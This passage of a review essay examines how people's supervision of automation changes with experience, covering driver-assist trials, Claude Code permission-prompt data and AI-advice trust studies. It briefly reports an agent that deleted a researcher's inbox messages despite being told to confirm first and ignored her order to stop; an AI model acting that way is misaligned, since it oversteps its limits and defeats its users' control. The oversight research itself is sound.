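| A | 3–4 | 6 min | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| B | 1–2 | 14 min | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| B | 3–4 | 4 min | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| C | 1–2 | 120 min | 31.8% | 15.2% |
| C | 3–4 | 53 min | 33.7% | 18.7% |

The percentages are shares of driving time. The minutes are each group's total in the analysed video, divided by the number of drivers.

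Reagan and colleagues compared these shares using odds ratios. The odds of distraction are the time spent distracted divided by the time spent undistracted. For group A with Pilot Assist, they rose from 5.7/94.3, or 0.06, to 18.8/81.2, or 0.23, which is a ratio of 3.8. The researchers' statistical model, which allowed for repeated observations of the same driver, gave 3.28. These are its estimates for all three groups, with 95% confidence intervals:

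| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 1.39 (1.04–1.85) | 0.87 (0.59–1.30) | 1.53 (1.26–1.86) |
| Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 1–2 | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 3–4 | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

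Distraction while using Pilot Assist rose in groups A and B, though the rise in group A was not quite significant on this measure. Group C was distracted about a third of the time throughout.

Group A's drivers seem to have been extra cautious at first and then become less so. In the first two weeks they were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end the rates were similar. Distraction with Pilot Assist rose more in group B and ended well above the group's level in manual driving. Distraction in manual driving also increased in groups A and C, so some of the change may have come from drivers getting used to the car or the cameras.

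The two groups also became distracted in different ways. In group A, the share of Pilot Assist time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, an odds ratio of 9.55 (2.73–33.4). Group B's drivers almost never let go of the wheel. They used electronics less, down from 6.7% to 1.3% of the time, but the time they spent on eating, grooming and similar activities rose from 1.1% to 24.0%, an odds ratio of 23.67 (7.18–78.0). By the definition of disengagement the researchers used in 2021, group B became less disengaged. Disengagement rose in both groups only when the measure included eating and grooming.

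In its correction, IIHS also gives 17 as the increase in hands-off driving since the start of the trial. In *Rinse and repeat*, however, the odds ratio of about 17 for the same ten drivers compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks. The figure for the increase since the first two weeks is 9.55.

### A month of ownership, a quarter of an hour of automation

A four-week trial can contain very little use of the automation. The average driver in groups A and B used Pilot Assist for only 16 to 18 minutes in the analysed video. Actual use was greater, because the researchers excluded other roads and video that was too dark to code, but the results come from the analysed minutes. Group B's 24% in the last two weeks amounts to about nine minutes of eating and grooming among ten people, so one or two long meals could account for much of it. Group A's hands-off driving in the same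 period totalled less than four minutes.

The confidence intervals are wide for this reason, and they may still be too narrow, because models of this kind tend to understate uncertainty with so few people. The researchers also made 91 comparisons across the three groups, and four or five would probably have been significant by chance even if nothing had differed.

Changes in who used Pilot Assist could also have raised the averages. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried it cautiously and then largely gave it up. Suppose two drivers use it for equal amounts of time, one distracted for 5% of that time and the other for 20%. Their average is 12.5%. If the careful driver stops using the system, the average rises to 20%, although neither driver has become more distracted.

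Group C used Pilot Assist far more, averaging two hours per driver in the first two weeks. At that rate, its average driver would have passed the four-week total of groups A and B on about the second day. If distraction rises during roughly the first 15 minutes of use, group C could have gone through the same change in a few days, and a two-week average would have hidden it. Reagan and colleagues could test this by plotting distraction against minutes of Pilot Assist use instead of weeks.

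It would also explain why these drivers were still changing after four weeks, whereas drivers' trust levelled off after five drives (185 km) in the study by Beggiato and colleagues. At the average speed in the Volvo trials, 16 minutes of Pilot Assist covers only about 27 km.

Group C differed in other ways, however. For this group, the researchers had recruited people who did a lot of highway driving and had emphasised the benefits of the automation in training, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Volvo dealers also updated the cars' software twice during the project. The first update, before group B drove, made the automated steering drop out less often, and the second, before group C drove, made the reminders to hold the wheel more noticeable.

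In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan says the researchers could not attribute the differences between groups to the software. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues suggest that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have led group C to become distracted sooner. This is plausible, but the groups differed in too many ways to single out one cause.

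It is also unclear whether the effect depends on automated steering. Reagan and colleagues found in 2021 that drivers using adaptive cruise control alone were no more disengaged than when driving manually. But *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) followed ten drivers for four weeks and found that disengagement rose more with the system than without it. Considered individually, phone handling and hands-off driving rose only in manual driving.

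Drivers can also learn how a car checks their attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) spent a month studying drivers who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. The car's first reminders to hold the wheel became more frequent, while more serious warnings became rarer. Drivers had learned to respond before the warnings escalated, and they spent more time on other activities around the time of the reminders. A manufacturer that counted only serious warnings would have wrongly concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive.

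### Owners and borrowers

If distraction grows with experience, people who own a car with partial automation should be more distracted than people who have just borrowed one. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), a study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, found this pattern in recordings from two earlier projects. One covered a year of driving by people in their own cars, and the other covered four weeks of driving by people in borrowed ones. The borrowers came from the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a project for NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, in which 120 people took turns with ten cars.

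The researchers examined short clips of driving, most of them 10 or 15 seconds long. Among owners, using adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping together raised the odds of doing something unrelated to driving by 50%, and the odds of an unrelated activity that needed the eyes or hands by 80%. A 50% increase in the odds means a smaller increase in the share of clips with such activity. If that share were 40% without automation, it would rise to 50%.

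Borrowers showed no such increase. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which funded the analysis, they were more likely to do other things and look away from the road when driving manually.

Dunn and colleagues suggested that the two sets of drivers were in different phases of learning. In the novelty phase, drivers test the system and do not yet trust it enough to look away. Later, they know the system well and may begin to rely on it too much. On this account, the borrowers were still in the novelty phase after four weeks, while the owners were past it.

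Some other results fit this account. Borrowers had more crashes and near-crashes per minute with automation on than with it available but off, which may mean they were testing the system's limits. There were only 54 of these events in total, though. Borrowers also sped more often with automation on (19% of clips, against 16% with it off), while owners sped less often (11% against 17.5%).

The drowsiness results fit less well with the idea that borrowers were testing an unfamiliar system, since testing should keep them alert. Borrowers showed signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of clips with both systems on and 3.4% with neither on. However, the novelty could have worn off long before the four weeks ended.

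The comparison cannot prove that drivers pass from one phase to the other, because no driver was observed doing so. Owners had chosen a car with these features and may have been more willing to rely on them from the first day. Borrowers received detailed training, while owners received no formal training from the researchers. Either difference could produce the same result without any change over time.

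The researchers matched each clip of an owner driving with automation on to a clip of the same owner driving with it off, at a similar speed and time of day and on the same day of the week. They did not match the borrowers' clips, so those with and without automation could differ in driver, traffic or time of day. They therefore analysed the owners' and borrowers' clips separately.

A better test would have compared borrowers' first week with their fourth, or owners' early months with their later ones. None of the report's 14 research questions concerned change over time. Even the owners' first recorded month might have missed early changes, since they could have driven their cars for some time before joining the study.

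The Volvo trials show that four weeks cannot be a fixed boundary between the phases. Groups A and B changed within that time, and group C was already distracted when the measurements began. If the phases exist, their length probably depends on how much people use the system, and perhaps on what they have heard about it.

### Six to eight weeks of commuting

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes a University of Utah project that followed the same newcomers for longer, partly to test whether drivers pass through these phases. Thirty people who had never used partial automation each drove one of five car models to and from work for six to eight weeks. The researchers encouraged them to use the automation on highways as often as they felt comfortable.

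On one randomly chosen day each week, participants had to drive without automation. The researchers compared that day with another from the same week that had similar weather and on which drivers could choose whether to use automation. They also covered the part of the screen that showed whether automation was on, so that the people coding distraction and fatigue would not know.

Drivers used automation for more than 70% of their highway driving. Neither this share nor the time they took to switch automation back on changed significantly over the weeks. By these measures, drivers did not start out hesitant and then use automation more, though an hour of supervised practice before the first commute may have removed some of the early hesitation.

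The cars' warnings did become more frequent. Most of the models issued them when the driver applied too little force to the steering wheel. Strayer and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that drivers had become more relaxed about monitoring, which would fit the later phase. The increase may also have come from drivers learning, as in the Tesla trial, that a small movement of the wheel would end the warning.

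Drivers also did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed, but the increase was similar with and without automation. This is evidence against the simple form of the phases hypothesis, which predicts that distraction will grow mainly when automation is on. Texting was unusually rare in the first week and roughly stable afterwards, so drivers may have avoided it while the cameras were new.

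### Choosing when to use automation

Drivers sent more text messages and showed more signs of fatigue with automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but neither difference was significant in comparison with the weekly day when they had to drive manually.

Drivers' choices could explain this, because they used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks. Suppose that a driver spends 70% of the commute in light traffic and 30% in heavy traffic, is distracted for 30% of the time in light traffic and 10% in heavy traffic, and uses automation only when traffic is light. If automation itself has no effect on distraction, the recordings will show:

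| Type of driving | Traffic | Time distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on | Light | 30% |
| Manual by choice | Heavy | 10% |
| Manual as instructed | Light and heavy | 24% |

Anyone who compared driving with automation to driving manually by choice would conclude that automation tripled distraction. The researchers found that several measures, including texting and fatigue, were also highest with automation, lowest when drivers chose to drive manually, and in between on the instructed days.

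Comparing automated driving with the instructed days still makes automation look worse in the example, at 30% against 24%, because those days include heavy traffic. It would be fairer to compare all driving on days when people could choose with all driving on days when they could not, and in the example both come to 24%. Because the study's comparison is biased against automation, the lack of a clear increase in texting or fatigue is reassuring, although 30 drivers are too few to rule out a moderate one.

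The same doubt applies to the Volvo trials, where people also chose when to use Pilot Assist. The analysis compared driving with Pilot Assist to manual driving on the same kind of road, but not in the same traffic. Traffic is less likely to explain why distraction grew from the first half of the month to the second, unless drivers also changed when they used the system.

Strayer and colleagues see drivers' choices as a sign that drivers stay aware of the road and adjust to it. This interpretation has some merit, because a driver who eats breakfast in light traffic and puts it away in roadworks is managing attention sensibly. But drivers can judge traffic more easily than they can predict the system's mistakes. The system may lose track of the lane markings on an empty road, or fail to detect a stationary vehicle that comes into view when the car ahead changes lanes.

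### Attention before and after

Participants also took test drives before and after the weeks of commuting. A researcher rode with them on two highways, one more demanding than the other, while they drove with and without automation. The tests included a detection response task, in which the driver responds to a repeated signal. Slower responses suggest that driving is taking up more of the driver's attention.

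By this kind of behavioural measure, drivers paid more attention to driving when automation was on than when it was off. After six to eight weeks, their attention with automation on had fallen significantly, but only on the simpler highway. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed no drop in attention or workload with automation on.

The fall in attention is the project's clearest evidence that experience changed how people supervised the automation, though they may not have supervised it worse. Working out what the car is doing should take less effort with practice, just as the students who used Manzey and colleagues' decision aid learned to skip unnecessary readings. Drivers may also have been more careful than usual with a researcher in the next seat. In surveys during the commuting weeks, they reported doing more things unrelated to driving with automation on and becoming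 more comfortable letting their minds wander.

### Drivers who noticed a pink bear

Experience may also help people notice what is happening on the road. In *Bears in our midst*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2021) tied a large pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket to the back of a car. The car overtook each participant three times during a one-hour drive on a Maryland highway, and the bear stayed in view for about 30 seconds each time. The researchers then asked participants whether they had seen anything odd about the vehicles in front of them and, if so, how many times.

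The 31 participants drove a Mercedes-Benz C300, and a bear appeared three times during the drive. Eleven participants regularly used partial automation in their own cars and drove with it on. The other 20 were unfamiliar with it, and half of them drove with it on while the rest drove manually. Almost all the familiar drivers remembered the bear, and they were the most likely to know how many times it had appeared. The unfamiliar drivers who drove manually did worse, and those who used automation did worst.

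Mueller and colleagues suggest that newcomers use up attention supervising the car, while experienced users can give more of it to the road. If so, a single session with beginners would make partial automation look more harmful than it is for regular users. The phases hypothesis would suggest the opposite result, if more distraction means noticing less.

These results call for caution because the researchers had no group of familiar drivers with automation off, so these drivers might have noticed the bear just as well without it. The familiar drivers had also chosen to use such systems in daily life, and may have differed from the newcomers in other ways. The researchers excluded five more people who kept switching the automation off, which could have removed some of the most cautious participants from the groups that drove with it on. The samples were too small for much statistical testing.

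The groups ranked differently on a second memory test, which asked about landmarks and signs along the route. Newcomers with automation on scored 75%, familiar drivers 73% and newcomers driving manually 61%. More of the newcomers with automation on already knew the road well, which may explain their high score. Still, the group that was worst at remembering the bear was not generally worse at remembering the drive.

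Eye movements give some support to the idea that noticing the bear depended on how people scanned the road. While it was in view, participants who remembered it and knew how often it had appeared spent 12.7% of the time looking to the side and the edge of the road ahead, compared with 5.7% for those who missed it. Some of that difference must come from looking at the bear, but the first group also looked at those areas more at other times (6.2% compared with 3.5%).

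Over time, the same driver can become both more aware and more distracted. Mueller and colleagues cite the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for six months and recorded her experience. She reported having more attention to spare and being more aware of the road, but also described the system as an "enabler" of bad habits at the wheel. The bear experiment could show the benefit more easily than the harm. A researcher had just instructed the participants, who knew that cameras were recording them and had half a minute to notice something bright pink. A driver who looks down at a phone for ten seconds would still see the bear, but could miss a car stopped ahead.

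## Approving the actions of AI coding agents, within a session and over hundreds of sessions

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a request by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Before the agent takes such an action, a permission prompt shows the user what it is about to do and asks them to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes these prompts as the default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and they remained the default for most individual and team users until August 2026. Anthropic has published an experiment on how people answer the prompts within a session, and usage data covering hundreds of sessions, so readers can compare short and long exposure for a single product.

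### One dangerous command per tester

In the experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed. Testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what was being measured.

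This is failure injection with one failure per session, the method Molloy and Parasuraman used with 36 students. It is much easier to do with a coding agent than with a car, because researchers can show an approval prompt for a deletion that never runs.

Only 143 testers refused the command (13.6%, 95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

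Moray and Inagaki object that a miss proves complacency only if the operator should have looked more often. This objection applies less here because the agent waits for an answer with the command on the screen, so no tester misses the command by looking elsewhere at the wrong moment. But some testers may have read the command without recognising the danger. Anthropic reports no comparison group that judged the same commands without other work to do, so it is unclear how many of the 910 approvals were due to inattention.

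Differences between the testers might explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which lack of knowledge alone would not. Anthropic does not mention assigning the number of earlier prompts at random, so that number probably depended on the task and on how each tester worked. Someone who approves at a glance gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them. Suppose careful testers refuse the command 25% of the time and hasty ones 5%, however long they have been working. If 60% of those who see it early are careful, and everyone who sees it after 50 prompts is hasty, the refusal rates will be 17% and 5% even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

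The experimenters could have avoided this by randomly assigning each tester to see the command at, say, the 5th or the 55th prompt, and giving everyone enough work to reach the 55th. As in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, this design would still not separate the effects of fatigue from those of the harmless prompts.

Fifty prompts is also a lot for one session. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, each made up of a user's instruction and the work that followed. Turns averaged about ten actions, which makes about 40 actions per session, some of which need no approval. Most sessions therefore probably end before the 50th prompt, and the 5% figure describes unusually long ones. Regular users would reach that point within days if the decline carries over from one session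 to the next, but many would never reach it if a night's sleep reverses the decline. Testing each person in a single session cannot show which of these happens.

The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer who approves the wrong command may lose a database, but the testers had nothing to lose and may have assumed that the vendor had made the environment safe. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, three of whom said they pay less attention to prompts in a controlled environment. Developers may therefore refuse more dangerous commands on their own projects than the testers did. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

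People refused far more often in a study where bad actions were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions by an AI agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. The study also differed from Anthropic's experiment in other ways, since participants had just practised on eight example actions and the tasks were everyday ones such as email and purchases. But the contrast fits Baddeley and Colquhoun's finding that people report more signals when signals are frequent.

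### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous command and a user who refuses none will differ by only 0.1 percentage points in approval rate. One would expect a 97% approval rate from careless users, but also from careful users whose agent seldom proposes anything objectionable.

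The figure for plans shows that users push back when they have a reason to. But users have more to disagree with in a plan, because it covers what the agent should do and which approach it should take. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that users made about 70% of these planning decisions but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. Someone who rejects a plan may do so because they prefer another approach. The experiment is better evidence of inattention, because the right answer there was always to refuse.

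Anthropic published these figures while arguing for replacing manual approval. Its August post announced that an automated check would become the default for most individual and team users. Its position is no reason to doubt that 143 of 1,053 testers refused the command, but the company chose what to report. It did not say how many testers met the command early or late, so readers cannot judge how precise the 17% and 5% are.

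### From the first sessions to the 750th

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares users with different amounts of experience:

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Under full auto-approval, the agent works without showing permission prompts. For the auto-approval measure, "new" users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and "experienced" users about 750. For the interruption measure, new users had completed about 10.

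The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, weekends included. The right-hand column describes very heavy users after at most five months. Someone who opens Claude Code twice a week would need more than seven years to reach 750 sessions.

These users may have become complacent and stopped checking after seeing the agent take thousands of harmless actions, much as some drivers in the Volvo trials began to let go of the wheel. Anthropic thinks they changed how they supervise instead. On its account, newcomers check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The company sees experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring.

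Some of the rise in interruptions could come from the switch to auto-approval alone. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, but a user on auto-approval has to interrupt it. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% on auto-approval, and experience changes neither rate. If auto-approval rose from 20% to 40% of turns, the overall interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9%. A gap that large between the two settings seems unlikely, so the switch probably accounts for only part of the rise. Anthropic could show how much by publishing separate interruption rates for the two settings.

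The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's list of common reasons why people interrupt an agent. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action is not on the list. A user who interrupts to correct a misunderstanding is following the work, but might still overlook a command that deletes the wrong folder.

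An interruption can also come too late because, unlike a refusal, it comes after the agent has started acting. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### Other explanations for the rise in auto-approval

Both readings assume that individual users changed. But Anthropic compared sessions according to how many the user had already completed, and auto-approval could rise along that scale for other reasons:

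- **Heavy users differ.** People who start five sessions a day may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning.
- **Light users leave.** Suppose that 20 of every 100 newcomers always use auto-approval and 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 give up on the product, the share among the remaining users is 40%.
- **Models improved.** A user's 750th session takes place months after the first, often with a better model. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Checking a better agent less often may be quite reasonable.
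- **People learn the settings.** Manual approval was the default at the time, so some newcomers may have wanted auto-approval before they knew how to turn it on. Anthropic suggests this explanation itself.

The share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell, from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, while more sessions went to running software, analysing data and writing documents. Users may be more willing to let an agent draft a report unsupervised than to let it repair a program.

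Anthropic takes the curve's gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily. But the average would also rise gradually if each user turned on auto-approval once and left it on, with different users doing so at different times.

Plotting each user's history would show whether they changed suddenly or gradually, and would prevent differences between users from being mistaken for effects of experience. To see how much improvements in the models contributed, Anthropic could compare users who signed up in October with those who signed up in January, after the same number of sessions. If the January group used auto-approval more from the start, experience could not explain the difference.

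### The same reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 individual reviewers of pull requests from AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve or send back. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and 52% of reviewers became more approving while 28% became less so. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

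The study compares each reviewer with their own earlier behaviour, so the rise cannot come from cautious people dropping out between the two halves. Yu and colleagues also checked that reviewers had not become more lenient overall. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

They conclude that habituation fits the results better than justified trust, because they would expect reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents to keep inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. However, reviewers often comment because they want something changed. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if people read just as carefully. The comparison with human-written code does not rule this out, because the agents' code may have improved while the human-written code did not.

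Yu and colleagues tried to separate experience from the passing of time by including both in a statistical model for each reviewer, and found that experience mattered more. But the two are hard to tell apart, because a reviewer's 50th review always comes later than their 10th. They also acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. With counts of the defects people approved early and late, they could have distinguished careless approval from deserved approval.

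### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Surveys suggest that both readings of the Claude Code data are partly right. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful with the requests over time, and 47.7% said they read them carefully. But 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary.

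Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found a similar mixture. While 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% often approved some actions without close review.

In a survey of developers, Wu and colleagues found no sign that those who give agents more freedom make up for it by using more safeguards or looking harder at the remaining prompts. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. None of their 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards was significant. This is only weak evidence against the idea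 that users exchange one form of checking for another, because the survey questioned each person once and some developers may always have been more relaxed about everything.

Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in a laboratory. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced defective code. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%) that the automatic checks missed. Participants who knew the programming language better did better, but those with more experience of agents did not. After 79% of their misses, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a developer's sense of being in control is a poor guide to whether they would catch a mistake.

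A visible failure seemed to help participants resolve hidden defects, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 when the defect came in the task right after one that had failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, an early failure had kept people checking for two hours. The 11 later tasks came from only six people, so the difference may not hold up, but it's possible that an occasional mistake by an agent does little to keep its user alert.

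The most direct way to tell complacency from better supervision would be to repeat the August experiment with regular users at different levels of experience. Anthropic could randomly assign consenting newcomers to see a fake dangerous command in either their 10th or their 300th session, and compare only those who eventually reach the 300th. Users who approve commands individually would see it as a prompt. Users on auto-approval would see it in the agent's running output, and would catch it if they stopped it before a real command would have done damage. Complacent users would catch it less often in the 300th session than in the 10th, while users who had learned to supervise would catch it at least as often. About 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 14% to 7%.

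## AI advice studied over weeks and months

The data on coding-agent approvals cover months of use, whereas most experiments on AI advice last a single session. De Jong criticizes the few longer experiments for measuring whether people rely on the AI appropriately but not whether they can still reason well without it.

Trust ratings, acceptance of wrong advice and unaided skill can change at different speeds. Trust ratings can fall within minutes of a visible error. Accepting advice without checking it becomes a habit only with repetition. A skill practised for years should take weeks or months to fade, and the person may not notice the loss until they have to work without the AI.

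Accuracy with the AI's help is a poor substitute for any of the three. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a new user accepts all its correct answers and catches half its mistakes. Together they are right 97.5% of the time. If a year later the same user catches only one mistake in ten, they are still right 95.5% of the time. The share of wrong advice the user accepts has risen from 50% to 90%, but joint accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points.

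### Two hours with an AI in one month

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested people both with and without an AI over four weeks. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain through an online platform. Of these, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. Each person completed a session of about 40 minutes in weeks 0, 2 and 4, with three steps:

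1. **Before the AI:** They judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated.
2. **With the AI:** They discussed the same four items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds each, then judged them again. The chatbot could search the web, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade people of the right answer.
3. **After the AI:** They judged four new items on their own.

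Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in week 0, 15 in week 2 and 26 in week 4. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who started with the right one kept it in 99%. These figures imply that people were right about 73% of the time before the conversation and 94% afterwards.

Accuracy without the AI did not improve:

| Unaided test | Change from week 0 to week 4 | 95% confidence interval |
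|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| After the AI | −15.3 points | about −23.8 to −6.8 |

The test people took before using the AI in the session is the better measure of lasting skill, because it came two weeks after their last conversation with the chatbot. The decline on that test was not statistically significant. The other test came at the end of the session, when people may have been tired or still used to having help.

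Rani and colleagues suggest that people became dependent or tired within each session and partly recovered before the next. But the two declines differ by only 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about ±12 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Nearly all of the decline in accuracy after people used the AI came from fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Either people became worse at telling real items from fake ones, or the later fakes were harder. People becoming more willing to call everything real would not explain this pattern alone, because their accuracy on real items should then have risen. The researchers used only 49 items, and their analysis allowed for differences between people but apparently not between items. A group that judged the same items without ever using the AI would have helped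 to show which explanation is right, and the researchers list its absence as a limitation.

Participants also used AI very little for a study that lasted a month. Each person spent about two hours in sessions and discussed 12 news items. By comparison, Manzey and colleagues' students saw an aid make 20 correct diagnoses in a single day. So little use is less likely to reduce skill than a month of daily use, which makes fatigue or harder items more plausible explanations for a decline.

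### Counting agreement

Rani and colleagues counted phrases in the conversations to find out whether people deferred to the chatbot more over time. They gave transcripts to another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced lists of phrases for each kind of behaviour. For example, "you're right" and "that makes sense" counted as agreement, while "I think", "I believe" and "maybe" counted as independent thinking.

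Agreement with the AI rose to 28.5% in week 4. The paper gives two figures for week 0, 23.0% and 20.9%, so the rise was either 5.5 or 7.6 points. Independent thinking stayed at about 7%.

These counts are a rough guide to what people were thinking. Someone who writes "the shadows point in different directions" is reasoning independently without using any of the example phrases, and "I think you're right" contains one phrase of each kind. The chatbot's side of the conversation also changed, with its questions to people falling from 36.0% to 25.7% by the same method of counting. A chatbot that makes more assertions and asks fewer questions gives people more to agree with, even if they are no more deferential than before.

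Even a perfect count of how often people agreed with the chatbot would not have measured overreliance, because the chatbot was usually right. The researchers had tried it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. If they had kept those six, they could have recorded how often people accepted a wrong verdict in week 0 and week 4, and explained the errors afterwards.

Participants' own accounts are also inconclusive. Rani and colleagues sorted all 67 participants into five groups by how their written answers changed. Eighteen began as sceptics and later said the AI had taught them something. The researchers describe these eighteen as feeling more capable while getting worse, but the decline they cite is the average for the whole sample. The sorting also seems uncertain, since they use the same answers from one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependency.

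### Early and late errors

Trust ratings can change within a session. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology had people estimate jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. When the AI was accurate, people's trust ratings rose over the course of the cases. Their reliance on its advice did not decline, but the published summary reports no similar rise.

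In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) then varied when the AI made a mistake. They had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing advice, to measure how far the advice changed each answer. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

Kahr and colleagues conclude that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of an occasional error. This fits models that keep a running total of successes and failures better than it fits Lee and Moray's equation, which goes back only one trial. The evidence is limited because a "late" error in a series of 14 cases can follow at most 13 correct recommendations. Also, the fall was significant after early errors but not after late ones, which does not prove that the two falls differed.

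Tolerating an AI's error is useful if the error was a one-off. But if an update has made the AI less reliable, a user with a year of good experience may take longer to notice than a new user.

### A faulty assistant over seven days

Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, spread a similar experiment over a week. Participants studied one text a day and took a five-question quiz on it. An assistant called PLANT recommended which parts of the text to read. Participants believed PLANT was automated, but the researchers had prepared its recommendations. On the fourth day, PLANT gave some participants a faulty recommendation.

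The researchers first tried one text a week for seven weeks, but only 13 of 75 people finished. When they shortened the study to seven days, 171 of 205 finished. They also replaced a prize lottery with payments of €35 to €52.50 and recruited through an online platform instead of their university, so the shorter schedule may not fully explain the higher completion rate.

Trust started at about 85 out of 100. On the fourth day it averaged 74.4 among people who received the faulty recommendation and 86.7 among the rest. A day later, after one correct recommendation, it had risen to 84.8 among those who had been given an explanation of the fault and 79.7 among those who had not, but this difference was not significant.

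Part of the fall in the trust score may have been accurate reporting. One of the questions that made up the score was what percentage of the time PLANT had performed exactly as instructed. Someone who kept count would have answered 75% after the fourth day and 80% after the fifth, close to what people without an explanation reported. That person might not have felt any differently about PLANT.

The ratings also don't show whether people changed how they studied. The full text was always available, and some participants said in interviews that they had read it to check the recommendations. A record of who opened it on the fifth day would have shown whether the fault led to more checking, as an early failure did in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

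### Ratings that do not move

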